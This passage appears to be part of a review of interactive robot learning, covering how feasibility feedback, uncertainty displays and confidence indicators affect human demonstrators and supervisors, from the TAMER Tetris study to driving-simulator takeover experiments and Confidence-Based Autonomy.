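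### Warning people about the robot's limits

Many teams now record demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and no robot present. This is quick, but a person can easily move faster than the robot or reach places it can't. The policy then learns motions that the robot cannot reproduce. In two recent studies, demonstrators received a score, called feasibility, that indicated when their motions exceeded the robot's limits.

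The calculation uses two models that learn from recordings of the robot making random movements. An inverse model estimates the command that would take the robot from one recorded position to the next. A forward model then predicts where that command would really take it. If e is the gap between this prediction and the person's actual next position, the later of the two studies computes

f = exp(−e / σ)

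for each of six components of position and angle, and averages them. The constant σ sets the scale. A motion the robot can follow exactly scores 1, and a gap of σ scores 0.37. Feasibility describes the robot's body, not the policy, so it isn't a measure of the learner's confidence. It may pick up data support indirectly, because the two models are likely to be less accurate for movements unlike those they learned from.

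In the earlier study, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2025), four people demonstrated inserting a pipette into a vial. Each gave 50 demonstrations without feedback and 50 with it. The feedback, shown after each demonstration, was a rotating picture of the path, coloured to show how feasible each part was. The method can also give feasible moments more weight during training, so the researchers trained policies with and without this weighting. The success rates below are averages across the four participants, with 30 robot attempts per policy.

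| | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 46.7% | 62.5% |
| Feasibility picture | 85.0% | 93.3% |

This layout separates the effect of the display from the effect of the algorithm. The display raised the robot's success rate by about 38 percentage points with ordinary training and 31 with weighted training. With ordinary training, it helped all four participants, though one had little room to improve because their robot already succeeded 86.7% of the time. Participants reported somewhat more mental demand with the display, but they were significantly more satisfied with their performance.

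A year later, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, added live feedback. Motors in the handle start vibrating when feasibility drops to 0.3 and vibrate more strongly as it drops further. Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks: moving a peg past an obstacle and into a vial, and tracing a circle five times. Everyone began without feedback. Five then used the vibration, five used the picture after each motion, and five used both.

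| Feedback | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Picture afterwards | 78% | 60% |
| Live vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Only the feedback groups' policies used weighted training, which makes the comparison with no feedback a little unfair, but this probably matters little. When the researchers retrained the policies of the group with both kinds of feedback without weighting, success was 88% in each task. Practice is another possible explanation, since the sessions without feedback always came first. But in the 2025 study, feasibility stayed low throughout the demonstrations without feedback, which suggests that people don't learn the robot's limits just by repeating the task.

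The best kind of feedback depended on the task. In circle tracing, the main problem was moving too fast, and a vibration lets a person slow down at once. Vibration also made the task more effortful and frustrating than the other kinds of feedback. In peg insertion, where precision mattered more, people benefited from studying the path afterwards. Each group had only five people, so some of the difference between vibration and picture may come from who was in each group. Takahashi and colleagues also describe ARCap, a 2025 system that shows people the robot's limits in augmented reality while they demonstrate. ARCap also improved the success of the learned policies.

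### Better data, better policies or better scores

There is good evidence that displays improve the quality of the data teachers provide. Coverage labels cut the number of demonstrations novices needed, well-chosen test runs nearly eliminated redundant demonstrations, and feasibility feedback kept people within the robot's limits. The inflatable sleeves described earlier also led to better demonstrations, but they were compared with a visual display rather than with no display.

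Several displays also led to better policies, the outcome that matters most. The evidence is most convincing for the feasibility picture, the coverage labels and the simulated maze runs. The round-nut experiment also supports this, but its result is for the whole interface, not the indicator alone. Of these displays, only the coverage labels directly showed data support, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of showing confidence. The evidence is much stronger for demonstrations than for corrections. In the one comparison of retrained policies after human-gated correction, the average gain was zero. In the earlier study where a learner predicted its teacher's next move, learning improved only when the learner started with a mistaken belief that examples could fix.

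An improvement in the displayed score is much weaker evidence, because teachers can raise a score without improving the policy. In the peg-insertion task, the vibration group gave the most feasible demonstrations, but its robots succeeded less often than the picture group's. Takahashi and colleagues found that the vibration group's motions varied more between demonstrations. Feasibility doesn't measure this variation, which probably made the policy harder to learn.

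Measured uncertainty has the same weakness. If a teacher demonstrates a bad grasp ten times in the same way, the networks in an ensemble will learn to predict the same grasp, so their disagreement falls even though the robot still drops the cup. Teachers who can see an uncertainty score may therefore focus on lowering it. This risk also applied in the Tetris study, where people saw such a score while they taught.

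## Can an uncertainty display make teaching worse?

One experiment suggests that an uncertainty display can make teaching worse. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reports that people who could see a Tetris-playing learner's data coverage gave it far more feedback than people who couldn't, but their learners played worse on average. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) extends the analysis and adds a simulation of what might have gone wrong.

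### Teaching Tetris by keypress

In Tetris, pieces fall onto a board, a completed row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. The learner chose where to place each piece. The teacher pressed one key to approve of the latest placement or another to disapprove, and could press repeatedly to strengthen the signal. This is evaluative feedback, so the teacher never showed the learner a better move.

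The training method, TAMER, learns to predict how much the teacher would approve of each possible placement. It describes each placement with 46 numbers, such as changes in the column heights and in the number of holes. The learner picks the placement with the highest predicted approval. If the prediction is 0.2 and the teacher presses "approve" once, which counts as +1, the software adjusts its weights to reduce the error of 0.8. If she presses nothing, the weights don't change.

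Li and colleagues recruited 70 people online, randomly assigned them to three groups, and let them train their learners as often as they liked for seven days. They excluded 19 people who never started or who returned under the wrong ID, which left 51. Sixteen of these saw only the game. Another 19 also saw a graph with one bar per piece, showing U, the three-neighbour distance score described earlier, on an axis marked only "high" and "low". The other 16 saw the game and a similar graph with one bar per game, showing how many lines the learner had cleared. The learning algorithm used neither number, so a graph could affect the learner's play only by changing what the teacher did.

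### More feedback without better play

After training ended, the team had each learner play 20 games. The increases in the table are relative to the group with no graph.

| Graph | People | Time spent training | Pieces played in training | Feedback given | Lines cleared per game afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | – | 926.5 |
| Data coverage | 19 | 128% more | 274% more | 390% more | 645.1 |
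| Lines cleared | 16 | 220% more | 565% more | 165% more | 1,241.8 |

The increases in feedback were statistically significant for both graphs (p = 0.016 for coverage and 0.034 for lines cleared). The journal article reports 3.9 and 1.7 times more feedback than in the control group, so the coverage group gave nearly five times as much.

The two graphs also changed how often people gave feedback. Dividing the group averages suggests that the coverage group gave about 30% more feedback per piece than the control group, while the lines-cleared group gave about 60% less. The lines-cleared group seems to have spent much of its extra time watching.

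The differences in how well the learners played are much less certain. The coverage group's learners cleared 30% fewer lines than the control group's, and the lines-cleared group's learners cleared 34% more, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.24 and 0.27). Li and colleagues state the result more firmly in their abstracts, writing that performance increased only when teachers saw performance information.

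Even those p-values overstate the evidence, because they come from one-tailed tests, which count differences in only one direction. The team had predicted that both graphs would improve play, but the coverage result went the other way. Two-tailed values would be about 0.48 and 0.53, meaning that if the graphs had no effect on play, chance would produce gaps this large about half the time. The p-value for coverage implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1,100 fewer lines per game to 500 more.

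Li and colleagues also point out that the coverage group did worse throughout training. This adds little evidence, because each point on the curve comes from the same people. When someone stopped early, the team carried that learner's final score forward, so a few weak learners could pull down the average at every later point.

An experiment would need about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between the coverage and control groups. Recruiting that many is possible, since Li, Hung and Whiteson tested TAMER on a Mario game with 561 people at a science museum in Amsterdam (*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*). Until someone runs the Tetris comparison at that scale, the best-supported finding is that the coverage graph made people work much harder without a detectable gain.

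### Why any keypress lowers the bar

The formula for U offers a plausible reason why the extra work didn't help. Suppose the three nearest boards that have already received feedback are at distances 2, 4 and 6, as in the earlier example, so U is 3.2. When the teacher presses a key, the current board joins the set of boards with feedback. Its three nearest neighbours are now itself, at distance 0, and the boards at 2 and 4:

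U = 0.55·0 + 0.30·2 + 0.15·4 = 1.2

When the teacher gives feedback, the uncertainty bar drops by more than 60%. The drop is the same size whether she approved or disapproved, and whether or not she was right, and she sees it as soon as the piece lands. Feedback alone doesn't raise the lines-cleared bar, which rises only when the learner clears a line.

Now suppose the placement was neither good nor bad. Normally she would press nothing, and the learner's weights would stay the same. If she presses "approve" to shrink the bar, the software moves its estimate for that placement towards +1. The same weights score every other placement, so her press can also change the learner's choices on boards she has already taught it to handle.

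Li and colleagues link this to a maxim from research on organisations, "you get what you measure". When they call the teachers "distracted", they mean that the teachers pursued the wrong goal, which can happen even with plenty of time to think. Teachers in this experiment could slow the falling pieces or pause the game, so they were less likely to miss a move while looking at the graph.

### Did teachers chase the bar?

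The team looked for signs of this in the boards on which people gave feedback, using principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few combinations that capture most of the variation. The first combination mainly reflected the height of the stack and the number of holes, and the second reflected the stack's shape, from high in the middle to high at the sides. From about the 300th piece, the coverage group gave feedback on a wider range of shapes than the control group, including many stacks that were high in the middle. Within the coverage group, people whose feedback was more concentrated trained better learners.

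This is consistent with teachers trying to move the bar, but it has other explanations. A weak player creates more odd-looking stacks, so poor play could have caused the wide spread of feedback. The coverage group also gave much more feedback, and a larger sample will usually include more extreme cases. And feedback on unusual boards isn't necessarily a mistake, as DAgger shows.

In the coverage group, people who scored higher on empathy in a personality questionnaire trained worse learners (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). The other two groups showed almost no such relationship. Perhaps empathetic teachers took the high bars as a plea for help and tried harder to bring them down. If so, they should also have given more feedback, but empathy had no significant correlation with the amount of feedback in the coverage group (r = 0.23, p = 0.45). The team calculated 24 such correlations, and only 38 people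 in the whole experiment completed the questionnaire, so the link between empathy and worse learners could easily be a coincidence.

### Simulating a distracted teacher

In the 2015 article, Li and colleagues tested their explanation by altering the control group's data. Their simulated teacher copied the real teacher's feedback. When the real teacher was silent, the simulated one pressed a random key with probability ε and otherwise stayed silent. If a teacher responded to 30 of 100 pieces, an ε of 0.25 would add about 17 random responses to the other 70.

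The team tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5, repeated the process ten times for each control-group teacher, and trained a new learner on each altered record. As ε rose, both the average U and the final number of lines cleared fell. At ε = 0.25, both were close to the coverage group's actual figures.

The simulation fit U less well over time. An ε of 0.25 matched the first 400 pieces, but after that the real teachers brought U down further than the simulation did. An ε of 0.5 matched the later period but made both the early U and the final score too low. Li and colleagues suggest that teachers pressed more keys at random once the learner had stopped improving, early in training. By then, bad feedback would have made less difference to the final score, so 0.25 could still predict it well.

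The simulation shows that random feedback could produce a drop of this size, but it is weaker evidence that the teachers gave random feedback. U falls equally for careful and careless keypresses, so matching the U curve shows only that the simulated teacher covered about as many boards as the real ones. Only the match in lines cleared is evidence about the quality of the feedback, and the coverage group's low score could be due to chance.

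The simulation also treats silence as no opinion, although a silent teacher may be satisfied, tired or looking elsewhere. Because it reuses recorded games, the random feedback can't lead the simulated learner into new situations the way it would in a live game. A more direct test would compare people's keypresses with a strong Tetris program's ranking of the possible placements on the same boards. If the coverage group were pressing keys just to lower the bar, their feedback should agree with the program less often than the control group's.

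### Would it happen with corrections?

Li and colleagues picked a simple measure of uncertainty that they expected would maximise the amount of feedback, without trying to find the best measure. It did increase feedback, but it may have drawn attention to the wrong boards. Of the 46 numbers that describe a board, 23 are squares of the other 23, and the published formula doesn't rescale them. When a column grows from one block to two, the square of its height rises by 3, but when it grows from nine to ten, the square rises by 19. Tall stacks can therefore have very different numbers even when they call for the same move. A measure based on the learner's own internal features might have pointed to more useful boards, but any measure that counts nearby examples without checking their quality would still drop after a bad keypress.

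The unlimited training time probably made things worse. The learners made nearly all their improvement within the first 600 pieces, but the longest training lasted about 20,000. After 6,000 pieces, only the coverage group was still giving much feedback. A teacher with half an hour in a laboratory would have less time to keep lowering a bar after the learner had stopped improving.

Evaluative feedback also differs from correction because its meaning depends on what the teacher expects. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people taught a virtual dog that had first behaved badly, fairly well or well. When they later judged the same action, they tended to give positive feedback if the dog had behaved badly before and negative feedback otherwise. A display that makes a learner look less capable could therefore change how teachers rate the same action. A correction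 such as "turn left here" doesn't depend on expectations in this way, although they may affect how often a teacher gives one.

Giving a correction takes more effort than pressing a key, and a teacher who knows the task will often produce a useful example even if she is only trying to improve a number on the display. This may be why the coverage labels helped in the object-sorting study, since even a teacher who only wanted to change the labels had to sort new kinds of objects.

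The risk is higher when the teacher's action may be no better than the policy's, as was often the case in *Q-OIL*. A supervisor who sees nothing wrong but takes over because a bar on the display is high is likely to add more corrections that are no better than the policy's actions, and the distance score would fall anyway.

### Related experiments

In Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, the learner was a virtual dog that slowed down when it was unsure. Sixty people used reward and punishment to teach it commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The software measured uncertainty as the entropy H of the probabilities that each action was the best one, then set the time per step, in seconds, to

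T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

A dog took a step about every 0.5 seconds when it was certain which action was best, and about every 1.8 seconds when two actions were equally likely to be best (H = 0.69).

People gave feedback more often when the dog was moving slowly. The variable-speed dog learned in fewer actions than one that always moved fast and in less time than one that always moved slowly. Training success rates did not differ significantly. So a signal of uncertainty doesn't have to harm teaching. As with the pauses in Thomaz's experiment, though, some of the benefit may have come from people having more time to respond.

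In Peng and colleagues' study, participants who were told that the dog's speed reflected its confidence gave significantly more feedback than those who weren't, but their dogs had similar success rates and needed about as much time and as many actions to learn. This is a milder version of the Tetris result, in which knowing about the learner's uncertainty made people work harder without improving what it learned.

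Random keypresses were also less effective at reducing the dog's uncertainty than at reducing the Tetris agent's. In Tetris, the first response on a board lowers the uncertainty bar whichever key the teacher presses. The dog's software treated each response as evidence about which task the teacher wanted. If two tasks start out equally likely, a reward might make one nine times as likely as the other. If the teacher then punishes the same action, the odds return to even and the dog stays slow.

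In *Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching* (Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2022), people without expertise trained an image classifier to recognise cards and could see its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Participants who relied on uncertainty to choose training images did not significantly improve the classifier, and they were no better at predicting its answers. This suggests a lack of benefit but does not show that the display made teaching worse. The teachers supplied examples, so the task was closer to demonstration than Tetris was. They also chose whether to rely on the display, so those who did may have differed from the others in skill or strategy.

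### Numbers that are harder to lower by bad teaching

One remedy is a confidence score that tends to rise only when the learner gets better at problems it hasn't seen. *AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) describes one for a program that learns to check students' arithmetic step by step. The teacher solves a few problems, then marks the program's own steps right or wrong, with a certainty percentage shown beside each step. In simulations, changes in this percentage matched changes in accuracy on unseen problems better than two standard methods did, which were no better than chance.

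Ten people each taught the program column addition and fraction arithmetic. Nobody told them about the percentages, but five noticed the figures and four used them to decide when to stop. Three of those four taught the program to handle every test problem in both subjects, compared with two of the other six. One of the successful teachers said she would have stopped sooner if she hadn't seen low percentages on problems she thought the program had already learned.

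These numbers are too small to show that the percentages helped, and Weitekamp and colleagues did not randomly assign people to see them. The percentages can also mislead, since one of the team's illustrations has two wrong steps at 97% certainty. The simulations don't show what happens to the score when a teacher marks steps carelessly, which would be the most relevant test for a display like the Tetris bar.

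Another remedy is to show performance beside coverage. A teacher who pressed keys at random would see the coverage bar fall while the number of lines cleared stayed flat, and might realise that her feedback wasn't helping. Li and colleagues tested the two graphs only in separate groups, so it is not clear which one a teacher would follow if she had both. The coverage bar attracts attention more easily because it responds to every keypress, while Tetris scores vary a lot from game to game through luck. Updating the bar only at the end of each game, next to the score, would remove the instant reward for pressing a key.

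Performance graphs have since become a normal part of some TAMER experiments. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used one as the standard interface for teaching a Mario player. But teachers can also focus too narrowly on raising a performance score, which may partly explain why some plants were left unlearned in Sena and Howard's five-test group. A performance display is safer if the software changes the test cases each time, because the teacher can then raise the score only by improving the policy more generally.

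## Do supervisors take over at better moments when they can see confidence?

The Tetris teachers could pause the game to think, but a person supervising a moving robot may have only seconds to decide whether to take control. She may step in too late to stop the robot from dropping a cup, or so early that she spends effort on something the robot would have managed alone and adds unneeded actions to the training set. A confidence display could reduce both errors, but she would have to watch it as well as the robot.

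Researchers have tested confidence displays with car drivers, pilots and people operating robots remotely. Those experiments can show whether takeovers become safer, but most of the systems didn't learn from the takeovers.

### When is a takeover worth making?

Suppose that taking over costs the supervisor c in effort and always prevents a failure, that a failure costs L, and that p is the probability that the policy will fail if she leaves it alone. She should take over when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the cost of acting:

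pL > c, or p > c / L

If a failure is ten times as bad as a takeover, the supervisor should take over when the probability of failure, p, is above 10%. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 situations would end in failure and she can't tell which. Then p is 5% every time, so she never takes over, and the 50 failures are as bad as 500 takeovers.

She now gets a warning light that comes on in 70% of the situations that would end in failure and in 20% of the others. That is about as accurate as PFD, the score based on disturbed copies of the network, was in simulation. The light comes on 225 times, and 35 of those situations, or 16%, would end in failure. This is above the cut-off, so she takes over every time the light is on. Counting 1 for each of her 225 takeovers and 10 for each of the 15 failures she misses, her total is 375. That is a quarter lower than without the light, even though 190 of the takeovers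 were unnecessary.

If a failure is only five times as bad as a takeover, the cut-off rises to 20% and she should ignore the same light. The total loss would be 300 if she followed it and 250 if she did nothing. A designer therefore can't choose one warning level that suits every task.

This example assumes that the supervisor learns nothing by watching the robot. In practice she sees many failures coming, and the light helps only with those she would otherwise miss or notice too late. As trouble develops, p becomes easier to judge, but she has less time to act. A display is most useful if it changes before the robot's movements do.

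### Deciding who controls the robot

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment closest to human-gated correction. Operators had to take a robot along a set path quickly without hitting anything, while also doing secondary tasks. The robot's reliability changed during the run, and the operators could change how much control it had. Their pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and secondary tasks, so they had a reason to choose the robot's level of control carefully.

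Twelve operators had no feedback about the robot's confidence, and another 16 had an indicator of it in one of two styles. Yanco, one of the researchers, summarises the results in a set of slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*. Operators with feedback had a better strategy for dividing control between themselves and the robot. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, but their trust in the robot did not differ from that of operators without feedback.

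This is encouraging because the operators themselves decided when to take control. But the two groups weren't closely matched. The average age was 37 without feedback and 22 with it, and younger people may have had more practice with video games or similar controls. More switching also doesn't necessarily mean better timing, since some of the extra switches may have been responses to trouble the robot would have handled itself.

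Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. That should reduce the workload, and it would suit a supervisor who needs to act only when something goes wrong. But she will also take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, so if the robot fails while its confidence is high, she will have no reason to look more closely.

### Safer takeovers in fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, ran a more closely controlled test with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group's instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat with its rate in numbers beside it. The rate rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened, and the panel flashed red for half a second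 at each increase. The other group didn't have this display.

Near the end, the car prompted the driver to take over because a stopped vehicle was seven seconds ahead. At 70 mph, that is about 220 metres, so the driver couldn't yet see it through the fog. Another car was passing on the right, which made a sudden swerve dangerous.

| Measure after the request | No display | Heartbeat display | Statistical result |
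|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | p = 0.032 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | p = 0.010 |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | Not significant |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed, so a higher minimum is safer. The minimum was about 1.1 seconds higher for drivers with the display, although the 95% confidence interval implied by the test runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. These drivers also made gentler manoeuvres without reacting significantly faster, which suggests that they already had a better idea of the traffic around them. A separate test supports this: when the simulator froze without warning and the screens went blank, the display group answered more questions about the driving situation correctly (p = 0.037).

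However, the display did not lead drivers to choose a better moment, because the car issued the request at the same point for everyone. The researchers measured what happened afterwards. A supervisor correcting a policy by hand often gets no request and has to notice the problem herself. The most relevant finding for her is that the display group was better prepared before the request arrived.

The conditions also favoured the display. It showed a figure calculated from the simulated fog, not a real model's estimate of its own reliability, and the only failure came when that figure was at its highest. The learned policies described earlier have much less dependable scores. Drivers without the display could see the fog, but their trust in the car didn't change with it. The other group's introduction to the display may also have helped, because the display linked thick fog to the car's uncertainty.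 Telling every driver that fog affects the sensors might have produced some of the same benefit.

### Where the attention comes from

Eye tracking showed that when the fog was thick, drivers with the heartbeat display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in clear conditions, 7 points more looking at the display, and 22 points less looking at the tablet. Drivers without the display did not change their gaze significantly.

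The display did not take attention from the road overall, because drivers could look at the tablet less instead. A teacher watching one robot has no other task to take time from, so any time she spends looking at a meter is time not spent watching the gripper, unless the meter also makes her watch more closely than she otherwise would. Drivers who had the display spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. A teacher who did the same over a 50-second run would look away from the robot for six seconds.

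Even in clear conditions, drivers who could see the heartbeat solved fewer search problems, and they reported significantly more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes, despite the red flash. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking for long if the car continued to drive safely.

An earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), described by Kunze and colleagues, produced a different pattern. It used seven bars in the instrument panel to show a car's uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars could look away from the road and do other things for longer than drivers who didn't, yet they took over faster when they needed to. They apparently relied on the bars for some of their monitoring. This could be valuable for someone overseeing several robots, but she would depend on the display to know when to look up.

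The amount of detail also matters. In a second simulator study, *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (2019), the same team replaced the overall figure with separate uncertainties for several of the car's functions. The effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, with less experienced drivers benefiting most. In interviews, drivers described the extra workload as a major obstacle. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, argues that people busy with another task are likely to miss changes on a display they have to look at directly. For robot supervision, this favours signals a person can notice while watching the scene, such as a sound or a change at the edge of the video.

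### Trust and performance can move separately

In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) describe ideal trust as rising and falling with the robot's actual performance. On this view, a display can succeed by lowering trust when the robot is performing poorly.

Two confidence displays tested in driving experiments helped drivers handle takeovers better, though they had opposite effects on trust. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a schematic uncertain face when the situation was unclear, which increased the time to collision, according to Kunze and colleagues. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that the face raised trust, while Helldin's bars lowered it.

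Drivers who saw Helldin's bars trusted the car less, but they looked away from the road for longer. They may have shifted some of their reliance from the car to the bars, which a question about trust in the car wouldn't measure.

In the heartbeat study, drivers rated their trust as a percentage during the drive. With the display, their ratings fell as the fog thickened and rose as it cleared, while ratings without the display stayed much the same. A designer would want this pattern, but an average over the whole drive would have hidden it.

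Trust may also depend on things a display doesn't change. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that operators' trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. That may help explain why confidence feedback improved control allocation in the 2013 experiment without changing trust.

Pilots face a related problem when they know, say, that an automated aid is right 80% of the time but not which fifth of its advice to reject. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and deal with ice during flight. Some could see the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw the aid's confidence judged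 more accurately how far to trust it, and Kunze and colleagues count the experiment among those in which uncertainty information improved performance.

A more recent experiment found no such benefit. Tatasciore (2024) tested people deciding whether to accept an automated system's advice, and showing them the system's confidence had no effect on their overall results. When the system showed low confidence, they rejected wrong advice more often than when it showed high confidence, but they also accepted correct advice less often. They also decided more slowly and reported a higher workload.

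People can respond to a confidence reading without becoming more accurate. In an invented example, a system gives a person 100 pieces of correct advice and 100 pieces of wrong advice. She accepts 90 of the correct pieces and rejects 60 of the wrong ones, making 150 good decisions. If a low confidence reading makes her more cautious, she might accept 80 of the correct pieces and reject 70 of the wrong ones, which is still 150 good decisions. In robot supervision, this would mean fewer late takeovers but more unnecessary ones. That may be worthwhile if failures are serious, but the supervisor has not become better at telling which runs will fail.

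Tatasciore also tested greater transparency, which meant giving people more information about the basis for the advice. This made them faster and more accurate, reduced their workload and increased their trust. For someone supervising a robot, the closest equivalent might be the waypoint display described earlier.

### What changes when the takeover becomes training data

The rule at the start of this section leaves out two things that matter in policy correction. The supervisor may fail after taking over, and her actions will train the policy. If q is the probability that she fails and v is the value of the new data to the learner, she should take over when

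(p − q)L + v > c

The driving experiments provide evidence about p and q but not v, because they show that drivers who understand the situation are less likely to crash after taking control. Suppose again that L is 10 and c is 1. If the robot has a 5% chance of failing and the supervisor has a 2% chance, the safety benefit of stepping in is (0.05 − 0.02) × 10 = 0.3, which is less than c, so safety alone doesn't justify it. If the situation is also new to the learner and a demonstration there is worth 1, the total benefit is 1.3, which is more than c, so she should take over.

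Confidence mainly helps a supervisor estimate p, while data support is a better guide to v. A supervisor who wants to prevent accidents may therefore need a different display from one who wants to improve the next policy, even for the same robot. v can be negative, because a poor correction can make the next policy worse.

A supervisor also can't always tell how large q is. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied 27 people supervising a robot as it explored. Novices rated their confidence in intervening at 7.0 on average, about the same as experts at 6.8, while people with intermediate experience averaged 4.2. But the novices' interventions had worse results than those of experienced people, and in some scenarios worse results than leaving the robot alone. Only 19 participants gave ratings, so the averages are rough. A supervisor needs to know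 both p and q, but a display of the robot's confidence shows her only p. When that confidence is low, the display could encourage an overconfident novice to step in where she would do more harm than the robot.

A late takeover can be more useful in teaching a robot than on a motorway, where a larger safety margin is almost always better. A supervisor who always steps in at the first sign of trouble keeps the robot out of the situations it needs to learn to recover from. The human laps in Super Tux Kart also lacked examples of recovery. If the robot can't break anything, the supervisor might do better to wait until it has drifted and then demonstrate the way back, even though this would count as worse timing in a driving study.

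Some methods also learn from when a person takes over. In the experiments for *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the system labels each step 1 while a person is in control and 0 otherwise, and records how far the person's action differs from the one the policy would have taken. *MILE* (2025) also models when and how people intervene. Its study participants watched three runs of the initial policy to learn what it could do, then took over whenever they chose. The model predicted their interventions better than two simpler estimators did. The method depends on that model being accurate.

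With such methods, a display changes the training signal as well as the supervisor's behaviour. If she takes over because a bar turned red while the robot was doing well, the system still records her takeover as a judgement that the robot needed correcting. The learner would then be training partly on its own uncertainty score. A designer could reduce this problem by recording what the display showed at each takeover, so that the training method can treat takeovers prompted by the display differently from those prompted by the robot's behaviour.

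Supervising many robots is closer to the conditions in the driving studies, since the supervisor has to divide her attention. A row of confidence bars could help her decide which robot to check first. But *HECTOR* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating robot fleets, cautions that no universal metric reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will still be sound once the robots carry it out, and the system relies on human expertise to check the plans. A supervisor would therefore still need to sample robots whose readings are good. Many teams avoid continuous watching by having the robot request a takeover, which the next section discusses.

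### How to test the timing directly

Any test of a confidence display has to account for large differences in how often operators intervene. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different amounts of experience corrected a robot arm that was learning to hang a mug. None of them had a confidence display. Each collected 25 runs in each of three rounds. After the first round, the shares of intervention were 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4%, so one person intervened about twice as much as the others. By the end, the cumulative shares had fallen to 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. If a study gave the display to two such operators and withheld it from the third, a personal habit could easily look like an effect of the display.

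A simulator would allow a more precise test. At each takeover, the software could copy the scene and let the policy continue in the copy. If the policy succeeds in nine out of ten attempts, the takeover was probably unnecessary for safety. When the robot failed, the software could go back one second at a time to find the last point at which a skilled operator could still have prevented the failure. Researchers could randomly assign operators to see the display or not, count early and late takeovers separately, and retrain a policy on each person's data. If the display reduced late takeovers but the retrained policies were no better, it would have made teaching safer without improving what the robot learned.

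## Should the learner ask for help instead of showing its confidence?

A supervisor can use a confidence display only while she is looking at it. The main alternative is a robot-gated method, in which the same scores trigger a request for help. She doesn't have to interpret the scores, because the designer has already chosen the threshold that triggers a request. She can do other work between requests.

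### Confidence-Based Autonomy

Confidence-Based Autonomy, first published in 2009, combines a learner's requests for help with corrections that the teacher makes unprompted. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes a learner that uses a classifier to choose from a fixed set of actions.

1. When the learner finishes an action, it reads its sensors. The classifier proposes the next action with a confidence c, and the software measures the distance d to the nearest training example.
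2. If c is above one threshold and d is below another, the learner carries out the action.
3. Otherwise it pauses and asks for a demonstration. It keeps reading its sensors while it waits, and carries on by itself if the scene changes so that both tests pass.
4. When the teacher answers, the software adds her action to the training data, updates the classifier and thresholds, and carries out the action.
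5. If the learner acts by itself and the teacher sees a mistake, she can give the action it should have taken. The software attaches her correction to the situation in which the learner made the choice.

Step 5 matters because mistakes often become visible late. By the time a teacher sees that the car is too close to the one ahead, the moment to change lanes has passed, but she can still teach the learner what it should have done then.

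The distance threshold is three times the average distance from a training example to its nearest neighbour. To set the confidence threshold, the software holds back some demonstrations, finds the ones the classifier gets wrong, and averages the classifier's confidence in those wrong answers. It does this separately for each boundary between actions. If the wrong answers at one boundary had confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, the threshold there would be 0.65. The learner would then ask for help in cases like the first two but still act in cases like the third.

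The distance test catches a mistake that the confidence test can miss. If the training examples form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle.

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing demonstrations for a simulated car. The car drove at 60 mph through slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move left or right. All five methods started from the same 300 demonstrations. The last column gives the share of a test drive that the car spent touching another vehicle.

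| How the demonstrations were chosen | Total demonstrations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's choice, without seeing confidence | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner's requests, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner's requests, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher's corrections only | 547 | 0% |
| Requests and corrections together | 703 | 0% |

Requests with separate thresholds needed the fewest demonstrations, but only the two methods with corrections eliminated collisions. Cars trained on requests alone stopped requesting help even though they still sometimes merged too close to other vehicles. In the combined method, requests supplied 83% of all demonstrations, but corrections made up 73% of the last hundred.

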